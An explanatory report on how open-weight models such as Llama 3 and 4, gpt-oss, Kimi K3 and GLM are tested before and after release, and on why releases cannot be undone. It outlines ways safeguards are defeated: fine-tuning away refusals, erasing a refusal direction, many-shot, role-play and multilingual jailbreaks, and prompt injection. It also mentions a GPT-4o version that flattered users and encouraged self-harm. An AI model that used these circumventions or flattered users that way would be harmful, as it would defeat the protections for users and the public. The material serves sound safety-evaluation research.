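# Scrutiny of Open-Weight AI Models Before and After Release

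## Open weights, irreversible release and the many-eyes argument

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, and the Kimi and GLM models from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Many supporters of open weights argue that publication makes AI safer because thousands of outsiders will find a model's faults sooner than its developer's staff can alone. The developer and a few outsiders it chooses examine the model before publication. Nearly everyone else can examine it only after the weights are public, when nobody can recall them.

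### What a downloader can do

A language model computes its response to a prompt through a very long series of arithmetic operations, and the weights are the numbers used in them. Training adjusts the weights over trillions of fragments of text until the responses are good. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) compares the result to a cake, because nobody can work out the exact ingredients and baking from the finished product. The weights are enough to run and adjust a model, but they do not show how it was trained, and most developers keep their training data and code private. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) describes most public models as open-weight rather than open source. Llama, for instance, is released without its training code and under a restrictive licence.

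The usual alternative to releasing weights is an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developer can still watch the traffic, limit it and block a customer at any time. The developer can do none of this when someone downloads the model and runs it on their own machine.

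The difference matters most for safeguards, the measures meant to prevent harmful use. Some safeguards are filters, separate programs that screen requests and answers, and a downloader can leave them off. Others are refusals trained into the weights, which take a little more work to remove. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that standard methods for training a model to refuse or forget have consistently failed within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning, and that the toughest defences other teams have attacked lasted several hundred steps. Thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to stop refusing are already in circulation.

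In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported in the post *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that leaving dangerous material out of the training data was more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training. Casper and colleagues caution that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

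Researchers who download the weights can also record and change the intermediate numbers that a model computes on its way to an answer. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, credits this kind of access with much of what researchers know about how shallow refusals are, including that erasing a single direction in those numbers can switch refusals off and that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of a response. A local copy also keeps private data on the premises and stays the same from one test to the next.

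In practice, not everyone can inspect a model this closely. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that running the largest Llama 3.1 model takes at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, which cost about $200,000, even when the model is compressed. At full precision, the chips cost more than $300,000. Small models run on a personal computer, but many would-be inspectors of large ones must rent machines or use a copy that another company hosts.

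### Why nobody can undo a release

A developer releases an open-weight model when it publishes the weights, whether or not customers could already use the model through an API. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the developer of a closed model can detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses are found, control who has access, and withdraw the model. The institute wrote that publishing the weights permanently removes these options.

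In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have reversed the release of gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it released that model with open weights in August 2025. Casper and colleagues noted in March 2026 that people were downloading it more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face.

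A developer still has some weaker options. Hosting sites can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a real barrier for casual misusers, though determined ones will find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but cannot make anyone switch to it. UK AISI recommended both measures in a 2025 post as ways to slow the spread of a harmful model and make it obsolete sooner, but did not present either as a recall.

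Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model at any later date but cannot close an open one. A mistaken delay therefore loses time but can be corrected, unlike a mistaken release. However, defenders and researchers go without the model during a delay, and Thinking Machines warns that a slow sequence of stages would leave defenders learning from models that are already out of date.

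### The many-eyes argument

The idea that wide access makes a technology safer comes from software. In his essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), the programmer Eric Raymond tried to explain why Linux, an operating system that volunteers around the world had built in public, worked so well. In what he called the "cathedral" style, a small group works for months between releases and tries to remove every bug before users see the program. In the "bazaar" style, the developer releases early and constantly, and treats users as fellow developers.

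Raymond's central claim, in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, is that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to somebody. His shorter version became famous: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." His reasoning depends more on the variety of users than on their number. Each additional user strains the program differently and brings different tools to the search, which makes it more likely that a bug that baffles the program's author will look simple to someone else. The searchers hardly need to coordinate with one another, only with whoever maintains the program. Linus Torvalds, who began Linux, corrected Raymond by pointing out that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands and fixes it. Torvalds thought finding the problem was harder.

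Raymond does not number the steps, but his account depends on five:

1. Access: many people obtain the program in a form they can study.
2. Discovery: one of them comes upon a fault.
3. Report: the finder tells someone who can act on it.
4. Fix: that person, or another, works out a correction.
5. Adoption: users replace the faulty version with the corrected one.

In early Linux, the last step required no extra effort. Torvalds sometimes released a new version more than once a day, and cautious users could stay with one marked as stable. Raymond concluded that developers who release often have less to lose when a bad version gets out.

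People have since applied the argument to AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, used the success of Linux to argue that open models would be safer than closed ones, as Nobel and colleagues recount. An industry letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), makes the same comparison. Its signatories write that open weights let a broad community examine how models behave, find vulnerabilities, develop safeguards and improve the models over time. In *Open letters about AI development*, the blogger Simon Willison (2026) counted 235 companies behind the letter, including OpenAI, which joined late, and read it as an attempt to head off American restrictions on open models. The signatories therefore had a commercial interest in the outcome, but they concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

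Parties with less at stake accept a more modest version of the argument. Bengio and colleagues judge that a wider pool of researchers makes it more likely, but not certain, that harmful flaws will be found. That judgment covers only access and discovery. People disagree about whether flaws in open weights are then reported and fixed, and the fixes adopted, as they were for Linux. This is partly because outsiders cannot send a developer a repaired piece of a model as they can a repaired piece of code.

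### The order of events in a release

Developers first test a model internally, including by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. Many then give access or information to external reviewers, who are people or organisations outside the company, before the weights are public. Some open an API first and publish the weights days or weeks later, which creates an API-only interval. Any scrutiny completed before the weights are published counts as pre-release review. Post-release scrutiny comes from people who have downloaded the weights or who use a copy hosted by others.

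| Stage | Who can examine the model | What they can examine | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | The developer's staff | Weights, training data, training code | Retrain, delay or cancel |
| External review | Reviewers whom the developer selects | Whatever the developer grants, from API access to the weights | Retrain, delay or cancel |
| API-only interval (not always) | Any customer | Requests and answers, sometimes fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Add filters, block users, withdraw the model, postpone the weights |
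| After publication | Anyone with suitable hardware or a hosted copy | The weights, and any documentation the developer publishes | Issue a new version, warn users, stop its own downloads |

Thinking Machines went through the first two stages with Inkling, an open-weight model released in July 2026. Its staff tested the model for dangerous knowledge, general misuse, and harmful content in 17 languages across text, images and audio. Four outside organisations got early access. Scale AI looked at general misuse, Handshake AI at conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI at weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research at scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned versions of Inkling to stop refusing, and found them no more dangerous than open models already in circulation. It concluded that the marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make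 possible, was unlikely to be material. This was careful work by the standards of the field, but the company itself chose the reviewers, weighed their findings and made the decision.

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. During that time it gave access only to selected security partners, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai published the weights after the two weeks of evaluation. Tse and colleagues present this as a good example of staged release, but Z.ai co-wrote their framework and was in effect describing its own conduct.

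Moonshot AI opened access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published test results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Such an interval lets people the developer did not choose test the model while the developer can still change its plans. But ordinary API users see only the model's answers. UK AISI's 2025 post explains that tests of inputs and outputs cannot measure what a model will do after someone has modified it, and that an auditor needs the weights to measure this.

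No rule requires all developers to go through these stages or sets how long each should last. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of practice in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly.

### Four kinds of flaw

Inspectors look for very different things, and a late discovery does not matter equally for all of them.

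A dangerous capability is a skill that makes serious harm easier. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI estimate that the task would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could do the same on a well-guarded network. The model did not malfunction, so there is no bug for a software patch to fix.

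A weak safeguard fails to keep users from a model's dangerous skills. When UK AISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, it occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. On a hosted service, the developer could respond with a better filter. Once the weights are published, users can train away even a strong refusal, so a test of the unmodified model overstates how safe the model is.

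Some defects harm users who intend nothing wrong, as the flattery in one version of GPT-4o did. Companies that build products on an open model inherit these defects and can introduce new ones. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. The people at risk from such defects have every reason to install a correction, provided they hear of it.

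The last kind is a false or missing claim in the documentation. Developers usually publish a model card, which describes a model's training, tests and limits. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found that Inkling's model card was much shorter than he expected from an American laboratory and had almost no information about the training data. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models give no results for tampered versions. Once outsiders have the weights, they can check a stated claim against the model's behaviour, but they cannot reconstruct an undisclosed training set this way. A developer can correct a document at any time, though by then people may have relied on it to decide whether to use the model.

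Kimi K3 had two of these flaws, since it was capable of attacks and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting them. UK AISI and CAISI reported both flaws four days before the planned publication of the weights. Most outsiders cannot study a model's weights until the developer has published them. This may limit the value of public inspection, since it usually starts too late to affect the decision to publish.

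## How Meta tested Llama 3 and Llama 4 before release

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its Llama 3 family, on 23 July 2024. In Meta's own comparisons, human raters liked the model's answers about as much as those of a January 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Meta also released a detailed account of its safety tests. Its account for Llama 4, less than nine months later, was far shorter. In both cases, outsiders received the evidence together with the weights, so they could not question it before the release.

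### Refusal training in Llama 3

Meta taught Llama 3 to refuse by fine-tuning it on hostile requests paired with suitable answers. It also included borderline requests, which sound harmful but are not, such as how to steal the spotlight from a friend. Meta then measured how often the model broke the safety rules and how often it refused harmless requests, using its own sets of more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability. Both rates matter because a model that refused everything would never break a rule but would be useless.

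Meta used some of this work to correct Llama 3 before release, so every downloaded copy includes the corrections. Llama 3 can read very long prompts, which exposes it to "many-shot" attacks, where an attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant goes along with harmful requests, then adds a real request at the end. Meta added examples of safe behaviour in such prompts to the training data, and reported that this neutralised attacks with as many as 256 invented exchanges. It also found that refusals learned in English carried over poorly to other languages, so it collected training data for each language.

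Meta kept the test prompts private, so outsiders could not check the scores. Meta acknowledged this and said it was why the comparison did not name competitors. The lowest rates of rule-breaking answers also depended on Llama Guard 3, a separate filter that downloaders can leave off. In English, the filter cut rule-breaking answers by 86% but roughly doubled refusals of harmless requests.

### Measuring uplift

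An uplift study measures how much better people perform a dangerous task with a model than without it. The people without the model can still use ordinary tools such as a search engine, so the difference between the two conditions estimates the model's marginal risk. A written exam for the model cannot provide this estimate, because a model might know a lot of virology but be little help to a novice, or help only with things the novice could have looked up.

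Meta ran two such studies on Llama 3, one on hacking and one on chemical and biological weapons. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024) describes the first in detail. Meta recruited 62 of its employees. Half were experts in offensive security, which involves attacking systems to find weaknesses, and half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each volunteer spent an hour attacking a practice target on Hack The Box, a hacking simulation service, with internet access but no language model. They then had another hour to attack a different target of similar difficulty, this time with Llama 3 405B as well. The researchers recorded how many phases of the attack each person completed, from surveying the network to gaining higher privileges on it, and how long each phase took.

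With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and spent less than two minutes less on each. Neither difference in completed phases was statistically significant, so ordinary variation between people could explain them. No novice finished either challenge.

Meta concluded that Llama 3 gave no significant uplift, which is a weaker claim than no uplift at all. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that success rates varied so much that the study could detect only large effects. The 22% gain for novices would be important if it were real, but everyone worked without the model first, so practice may explain part of it. Other features of the study may have hidden a benefit. Wan and colleagues suspect that some volunteers felt rushed when the second stage ran into their meetings, and that others let the model finish long answers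 to give the observers a complete record.

In its study of chemical and biological weapons, Meta put participants into teams of two and gave each team six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, including how to acquire, produce, weaponise and deliver the agent. Some teams had no formal training in science or operations, and others had some training and practical experience. The control teams could use only the internet. The remaining teams also had Llama 3, which Meta had equipped with web search, tools for running code and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers.

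Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored each plan for scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and probability of success. To reduce individual bias, Meta used a Delphi process, in which experts give their own judgments and then reconsider them in light of the others'. Meta found no significant difference between teams with and without Llama 3, either overall or when it analyzed the 70B and 405B models and the chemical and biological scenarios separately. It judged that releasing the models carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

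This was the better of the two designs. A separate control group removes the effect of practice, and the tools and papers made for a fairer test of the model's usefulness than a plain chat window would have. Meta ran a preliminary study to work out how many participants it needed, but it did not publish the number of teams, their scores or the smallest effect the main study could have detected, so readers cannot tell whether the study could have missed a moderate uplift. Because the teams only wrote plans, the study also could not show whether Llama 3 would help with the laboratory work.

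### What the uplift studies leave out

An uplift study tests one version of a model, and the choice of version can determine the result. If the model still refuses dangerous requests, participants may get little help from it, and the study measures the refusals as much as the model's knowledge. This would be a fair test of a hosted service, but not of an open-weight release, where users can train the refusals away.

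In another test, on phishing (tricking people by message into compromising their own security), Wan and colleagues used "helpful-only" versions of Llama 3, without the usual safety tuning, so that refusals would not mask the model's abilities. They do not mention using such versions in the hacking study, and Meta does not say whether it used them in the chemical and biological study. If the models in those two studies still refused harmful requests, the results may understate what Llama 3 could do for a determined attacker.

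Fine-tuning can also make a model more capable in a dangerous subject, if someone has suitable material to train it on. Meta did not describe running either study with a model trained this way. OpenAI included such training in its own tests when it released gpt-oss in 2025.

Released weights also stay in circulation while the software around them improves. Meta's studies measured what people could do with Llama 3 and the tools of mid-2024. Wan and colleagues point out that researchers at Google had already improved language models' scores on finding software flaws by giving them extra tools and letting them work in several steps. Meta could repeat its studies as such tools improve, but it could no longer restrict access to Llama 3 if the results changed.

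### The other tests in CyberSecEval 3

CyberSecEval 3 is a set of tests for eight risks. Four concern third parties, such as the victims of an attack, and four concern people who build or use applications based on a model.

In the phishing test, the model had to win the trust of a victim simulated by another language model and persuade it to do something unsafe, such as opening a malicious attachment. Wan and colleagues ran 250 cases for each model, and four people graded a small sample on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). Llama 3 405B averaged 2.62, compared with 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo and 1.53 for Mixtral 8x22B, another open-weight model. The researchers concluded that Llama 3 was unlikely to pose a greater risk than models the public could already use, but conceded that simulated victims may not behave like real people.

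Another test had the model attempt a ransomware attack by itself on a Windows server with known weaknesses. Over 85 runs, the model was good at finding open ports and network services but never broke in. Wan and colleagues rated the risk of autonomous attacks as low, but warned that skilled users might get better results by fine-tuning the model, prompting it better or building it into a more elaborate agent. Open-weight models have since become much more capable at this kind of task, as Kimi K3's simulated network attack shows, though the two simulations differed.

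Llama 3 405B was 22% more successful than GPT-4 Turbo at exploiting deliberate flaws in small, artificial programs. Wan and colleagues did not think this was a breakthrough, because real programs are far larger.

The tests for application builders found more ordinary defects. In about 22% of prompt-injection attacks, text from an untrusted source overrode the instructions the model was supposed to follow. When the model completed programmers' code, about 31% of its suggestions were insecure. Other leading models had similar failure rates. Meta published filters against both problems. They are more useful here than against a malicious downloader, because a company building a product has good reason to leave them on.

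Wan and colleagues published all the parts of CyberSecEval 3 that do not need human participants or graders. Anyone with the weights can run these tests and compare the results with Meta's, so they are the easiest part of Meta's safety testing to check.

### The red team and the limits Meta admitted

Meta also ran repeated red-teaming exercises during development. Its red team consisted of specialists in cybersecurity, attacks on machine-learning systems, responsible AI and "integrity" (the tech industry's term for work against harmful content), along with people who knew particular languages and markets. Internal and external experts helped list the risks and plan more focused attacks. Meta did not name the external experts or explain what access they had.

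The team found that long conversations produced more harmful answers than single requests. An attacker could begin with an innocent question and escalate gradually, present the request as fiction, give the model a character to play, or mix several languages in one prompt. Early versions sometimes carried out a harmful action when a user asked for several tools at once and hid that action among harmless ones. Meta used these findings to improve its benchmarks and training data. It described the kinds of attack that had worked but gave no success rates.

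A team of experts assessed whether the model could produce material that puts children at risk. They used in-depth red-teaming sessions to widen the tests and guide further fine-tuning. Content specialists ran additional exercises that accounted for conditions in particular markets. Meta published no results from this work. It had good reason to withhold the prompts, which could help abusers, but it could have published an overall failure rate with little risk.

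Meta conceded that no testing could guarantee finding every risk. It warned that Llama 3 might still produce harmful content, especially in languages other than English or when skilled attackers tried to elicit it, and that malicious users might find new ways around the model's refusals. Meta hoped outside developers would use and contribute to its published safety tools, which are filters separate from the model that can be improved without changing its weights.

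### The Llama 4 model card

In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout with 109 billion parameters and Maverick with 400 billion. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of the public documents, lists a base version of each, which has been through only the main phase of training, and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. It is usually during fine-tuning that developers train models to refuse some requests, so someone who wants an unrestricted model can start from the base version.

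In the Llama 4 model card, Meta named three "critical risk areas" for its safety tests. The first was help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials. Meta wrote that it used "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" to assess whether Llama 4 could meaningfully increase the ability of malicious actors to plan or carry out attacks with chemical or biological weapons. The Llama 3 uplift study addressed the same question, but Meta did not state whether it had run another study with human participants or what the Llama 4 evaluations found.

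The second area was child safety. Meta filtered its training data, asked a team of experts to assess the trained model, and used their findings for more fine-tuning and red-teaming. It also extended its tests to prompts with several images and to more languages, but again did not report the results.

Meta published a conclusion only for the third area, cyberattacks. It identified the abilities an attacker would need from a model, designed challenges to test for them, and ran the challenges on Llama 4 and its competitors. It found that the Llama 4 models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". For this test, the model card does not give scores, name the competitors or describe the challenges.

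This conclusion also uses a different standard from the one for Llama 3, where Meta had asked whether people attacked more successfully with the model than with a search engine. A model could give ordinary criminals a good deal of help without enabling a catastrophe. The new wording probably comes from the Frontier AI Framework, Meta's policy for its most advanced models. According to the summary in *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI governance documents, the policy focuses on potential catastrophic outcomes.

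Meta also said little about who had helped with Llama 4. It wrote that "we partner early with subject-matter experts in critical risk areas", according to ConductAtlas, a website that compares companies' policy documents. Meta had said that some of the experts for Llama 3 came from outside the company, but it did not make clear whether this was true for Llama 4.

The model card is much more exact about what the models do well. Maverick, for example, scored 69.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 43.4% on a programming test. Meta's *Llama 4*, the company's current web page for the models, lists benchmark scores and download links but no safety test results.

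### Undisclosed tests and missing tests

A gap in a model card does not prove that the developer skipped a test. In December 2025, the *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models graded what Meta had disclosed about Llama 4, with one point available per item. Nine items cover the model's risks and the measures against them. Meta earned one of those points, for listing the risks it had considered. It earned a separate point for publishing risk thresholds, which define when a risk is too high for release.

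Under the scoring rules, a developer can earn the point for outside evaluation before release either by naming the evaluators and the terms they worked under or by stating that no outsiders evaluated the model. Meta did neither, so its score of zero leaves open whether anyone outside the company tested Llama 4 before release. The same is true of the item on contractors paid to evaluate risks.

Other gaps concern work that Meta claims to have done. According to its Frontier AI Framework, as quoted by Stanford CRFM, Meta assesses the "residual risk" after safeguards are in place. Research and product teams review the assessment, joined by reviewers from several disciplines when necessary. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards. Stanford CRFM withheld the point because Meta had not published the results. The quoted passage does not mention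 a vote or veto for anyone outside Meta.

This record therefore doesn't establish whether Meta left out any particular test of Llama 4. Meta may have commissioned thorough outside tests and kept them confidential, or it may have commissioned none. It is also unclear whether Meta tested versions without refusals. Stanford CRFM found no information about the stages of the release or who had special access to the model, so outsiders cannot work out how long any reviewers would have had.

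The Stanford report also has an item on how much computing power and time the model needs to perform a specified task. The entry for Meta reads: "The model weights are openly available, any developer can benchmark inference". Stanford CRFM gave no point for this because Meta had not disclosed a figure. The reply is reasonable enough for this item, since outsiders can take the measurements on their own machines. But open weights cannot replace disclosure about pre-release review, because experimenting with the weights cannot reveal who tested the model beforehand or what they told Meta.

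### What outsiders could check

| Subject | Published for Llama 3 | Published for Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Design and results of the uplift study, and code for the automated tests | A general method and one conclusion |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Design and conclusion of the uplift study, without team numbers or scores | A general method, no result |
| Child safety | A general method, no result | A general method, no result |
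| External experts | Mentioned but not named | Unclear whether the experts were external |

An outsider can use the Llama 3 documents to rerun the automated cyber tests and check Meta's figures. A laboratory with enough money could also repeat the hacking study with more participants, or with a version of the model that never refuses. The chemical and biological study is harder to repeat. Another team could copy its outline but would not know how many participants Meta used, and could not compare its scores with Meta's.

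Outsiders can do as much with Llama 4's weights as they could with Llama 3's. They can design their own tests, remove the model's refusals and measure what it can do without them. But they have no result from Meta to compare with their own. If an independent team found that Llama 4 gave substantial help with a biological weapon, nobody outside Meta could tell whether the company had missed this or had seen it and judged it acceptable. Stanford CRFM found that Meta had not published the code and prompts behind its capability scores either. Even a published score may not describe the model that people download. The Decoder reported that Meta had entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 on a popular chatbot leaderboard.

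Meta therefore documented Llama 3 better than Llama 4, though it designed both studies, supplied the volunteers for one and interpreted the results itself. It described its Llama 3 methods in enough detail for others to criticise them. The Llama 4 model card contains much less detail, which a reader could easily mistake for a cleaner record.

### Meta's open releases since Llama 4

In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model in its next family, as a closed model. In June, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Meta as the only major American developer still resisting federal review of its models.

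Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a small model of 30 billion parameters that can run on personal computers. Meta said it had assessed the model for open-weight release "across all relevant categories", Verdict reported. It also said it would focus on open-weight language models and promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). But when Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Meta also intends to keep Muse Wonder, a more advanced model, proprietary, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

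On 15 October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), in some respects discloses more about safety than the Llama 4 model card. Meta acknowledged that open weights raise particular concerns and said it had therefore given the model additional safety training. It reported that the model had met the release thresholds in Meta's current safety framework, and referred readers to the model card for detailed results. The full evaluation report was not ready, and Meta promised it "soon", so the weights were available to download before the report was.

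## How OpenAI tested gpt-oss and what its external reviewers could see

OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. The larger has about 117 billion parameters and fits on a single data-centre chip, while the smaller can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Before the release, OpenAI trained the larger model to be as dangerous as it could make it and then measured the result, which Meta had not described doing with Llama. It also let three outside parties criticise the method while there was still time to change the tests, but OpenAI itself decided whether to publish.

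### Tests of the unmodified models

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model resisted jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) about as well as o4-mini, one of the company's closed models. Gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers about 98% of the time or more in each of four categories of harmful request.

The gpt-oss models were worse than o4-mini at following the instructions of the company running them. In one test, those instructions forbade the model to say "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and a user tried to make it say so anyway. gpt-oss-120b followed the instructions in 78% of cases and gpt-oss-20b in 64%, compared with 92% for o4-mini. Both gpt-oss models also often made up facts. Without web access, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers to 78% of a set of short factual questions and gpt-oss-20b to 91%, compared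 with 75% for o4-mini.

A company that builds a product on gpt-oss needs to know about these weaknesses and can add filters or fine-tune the model in response. But these tests only measure how the model behaves when users leave it unmodified.

### Malicious fine-tuning

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how OpenAI tried to drop that assumption. They write that earlier developers, including Llama 3's, estimated the harm from open weights by measuring how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Such measurements miss what an attacker could do by training the model further.

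Testing only the released version of a model can miss much of what it can do after fine-tuning. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored 71.5%.

OpenAI calls its method malicious fine-tuning (MFT). Its first aim is to remove refusals, which OpenAI did by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did no worse on a benchmark of hard science questions. The second aim is to raise the model's ability in a dangerous subject by training it further on relevant tasks, with tools such as a web browser. Wallace and colleagues published only an outline of the procedure and did not release the fine-tuned models.

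OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on a finished one. It would be much more capable than the hobbyists who publish "uncensored" copies of open models, and OpenAI gave it the company's own best training methods. The assumption still leaves out actors with much more to spend. METR (2025), a research non-profit that tests AI systems and one of the three external reviewers, gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate reasons and then publishes the new weights for anyone to use. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider whether such actors could make gpt-oss dangerous.

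OpenAI fine-tuned a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, for biology and for hacking. It considered this version similar in ability to the one it released. It left out AI self-improvement, the third category in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, because it thought the model was too far from the danger level for a little more training to matter.

### The biology results

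Under the Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI used four main tests as stand-ins for this:

- A multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the kind people pick up by working in a field rather than by reading about it.
- The long questions on biological threats, which examiners designed with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific.
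- ProtocolQA, in which the model has to work out what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure and how to fix it.
- TroubleshootingBench, a new test of the same skill. It uses procedures that scientists wrote down from their own laboratory work, so the model cannot have seen the answers online.

The table gives the scores as percentages. An 80th-percentile baseline is a score that only about one expert in five beats.

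| Test | gpt-oss-120b, unmodified | gpt-oss-120b, fine-tuned | Best other open model | OpenAI o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 63 (80th percentile), 80 (consensus answer) |
| Long questions | 0 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen 3 Thinking) | 72.0 | About 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1) | 39.2 | 42 (median), 54 (stricter baseline) |
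| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1) | 32.2 | 36.4 (80th percentile) |

The fine-tuned model was far better than the experts at answering long written questions, but much worse at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Extra training added less than three points on either test of finding mistakes, even though OpenAI had trained the model on similar problems. Wallace and colleagues also let several copies of the model vote on each answer in the tacit-knowledge test, but this did not raise the score.

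Whether the models outperformed experts on tacit knowledge depends on the baseline. Every model in the comparison beat the 80th-percentile expert, but none matched the experts' consensus answer. According to the paper's text, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher on tacit knowledge than o3, OpenAI's strongest comparison model, but the paper's chart and the model card both show o3 ahead.

OpenAI tried to limit gpt-oss's knowledge of biology from the start by filtering hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halving the amount of some biological data. To test whether the halving had worked, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but had not had that reduction. After OpenAI removed the refusals from both models, they did about equally well in biology, which suggests that the halving did little. This is consistent with UK AISI's finding that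 filtering is a strong defence, since halving the data on a subject is very different from removing the dangerous parts.

None of these tests involved a novice. The definition of High concerns what people can do with the model, which is what Meta had tried to measure with its uplift studies. OpenAI measured what the model could do by itself and inferred how much it would help people. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that most of the tests are harmless stand-ins for steps where an attacker might get stuck. A commenter with laboratory experience, responding to one critique of the results, pointed out that much of the work depends on physical skills, such as holding a pipette without contaminating a sample, which written tests hardly measure. A model could therefore do well on the tests and still be little use to a beginner. It could also help a beginner in ways the tests do not capture.

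### The comparison with other open models

To estimate the marginal risk of the release, OpenAI also ran the biology tests on three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It used jailbreaks to get around their refusals, but did not fine-tune them for harm or give them the browsing tools that gpt-oss had. Wallace and colleagues admit that this underestimates what an attacker could get from these models.

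The shortcut makes gpt-oss look worse rather than better. If the other models are more dangerous than their scores indicate, gpt-oss adds less to what attackers already have than it appears to. The comparison cannot show how the four models would rank if someone fine-tuned all of them.

OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1 as its main point of comparison and added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking when they came out partway through the work. The additions made a large difference on tacit knowledge, where the fine-tuned gpt-oss was seven points ahead of DeepSeek R1 but only about one point ahead of Kimi K2. DeepSeek R1 had already scored higher than gpt-oss on the long questions, and it remained the strongest of the other models on the two troubleshooting tests. Within a few weeks, other companies' releases had made gpt-oss look like less of an advance.

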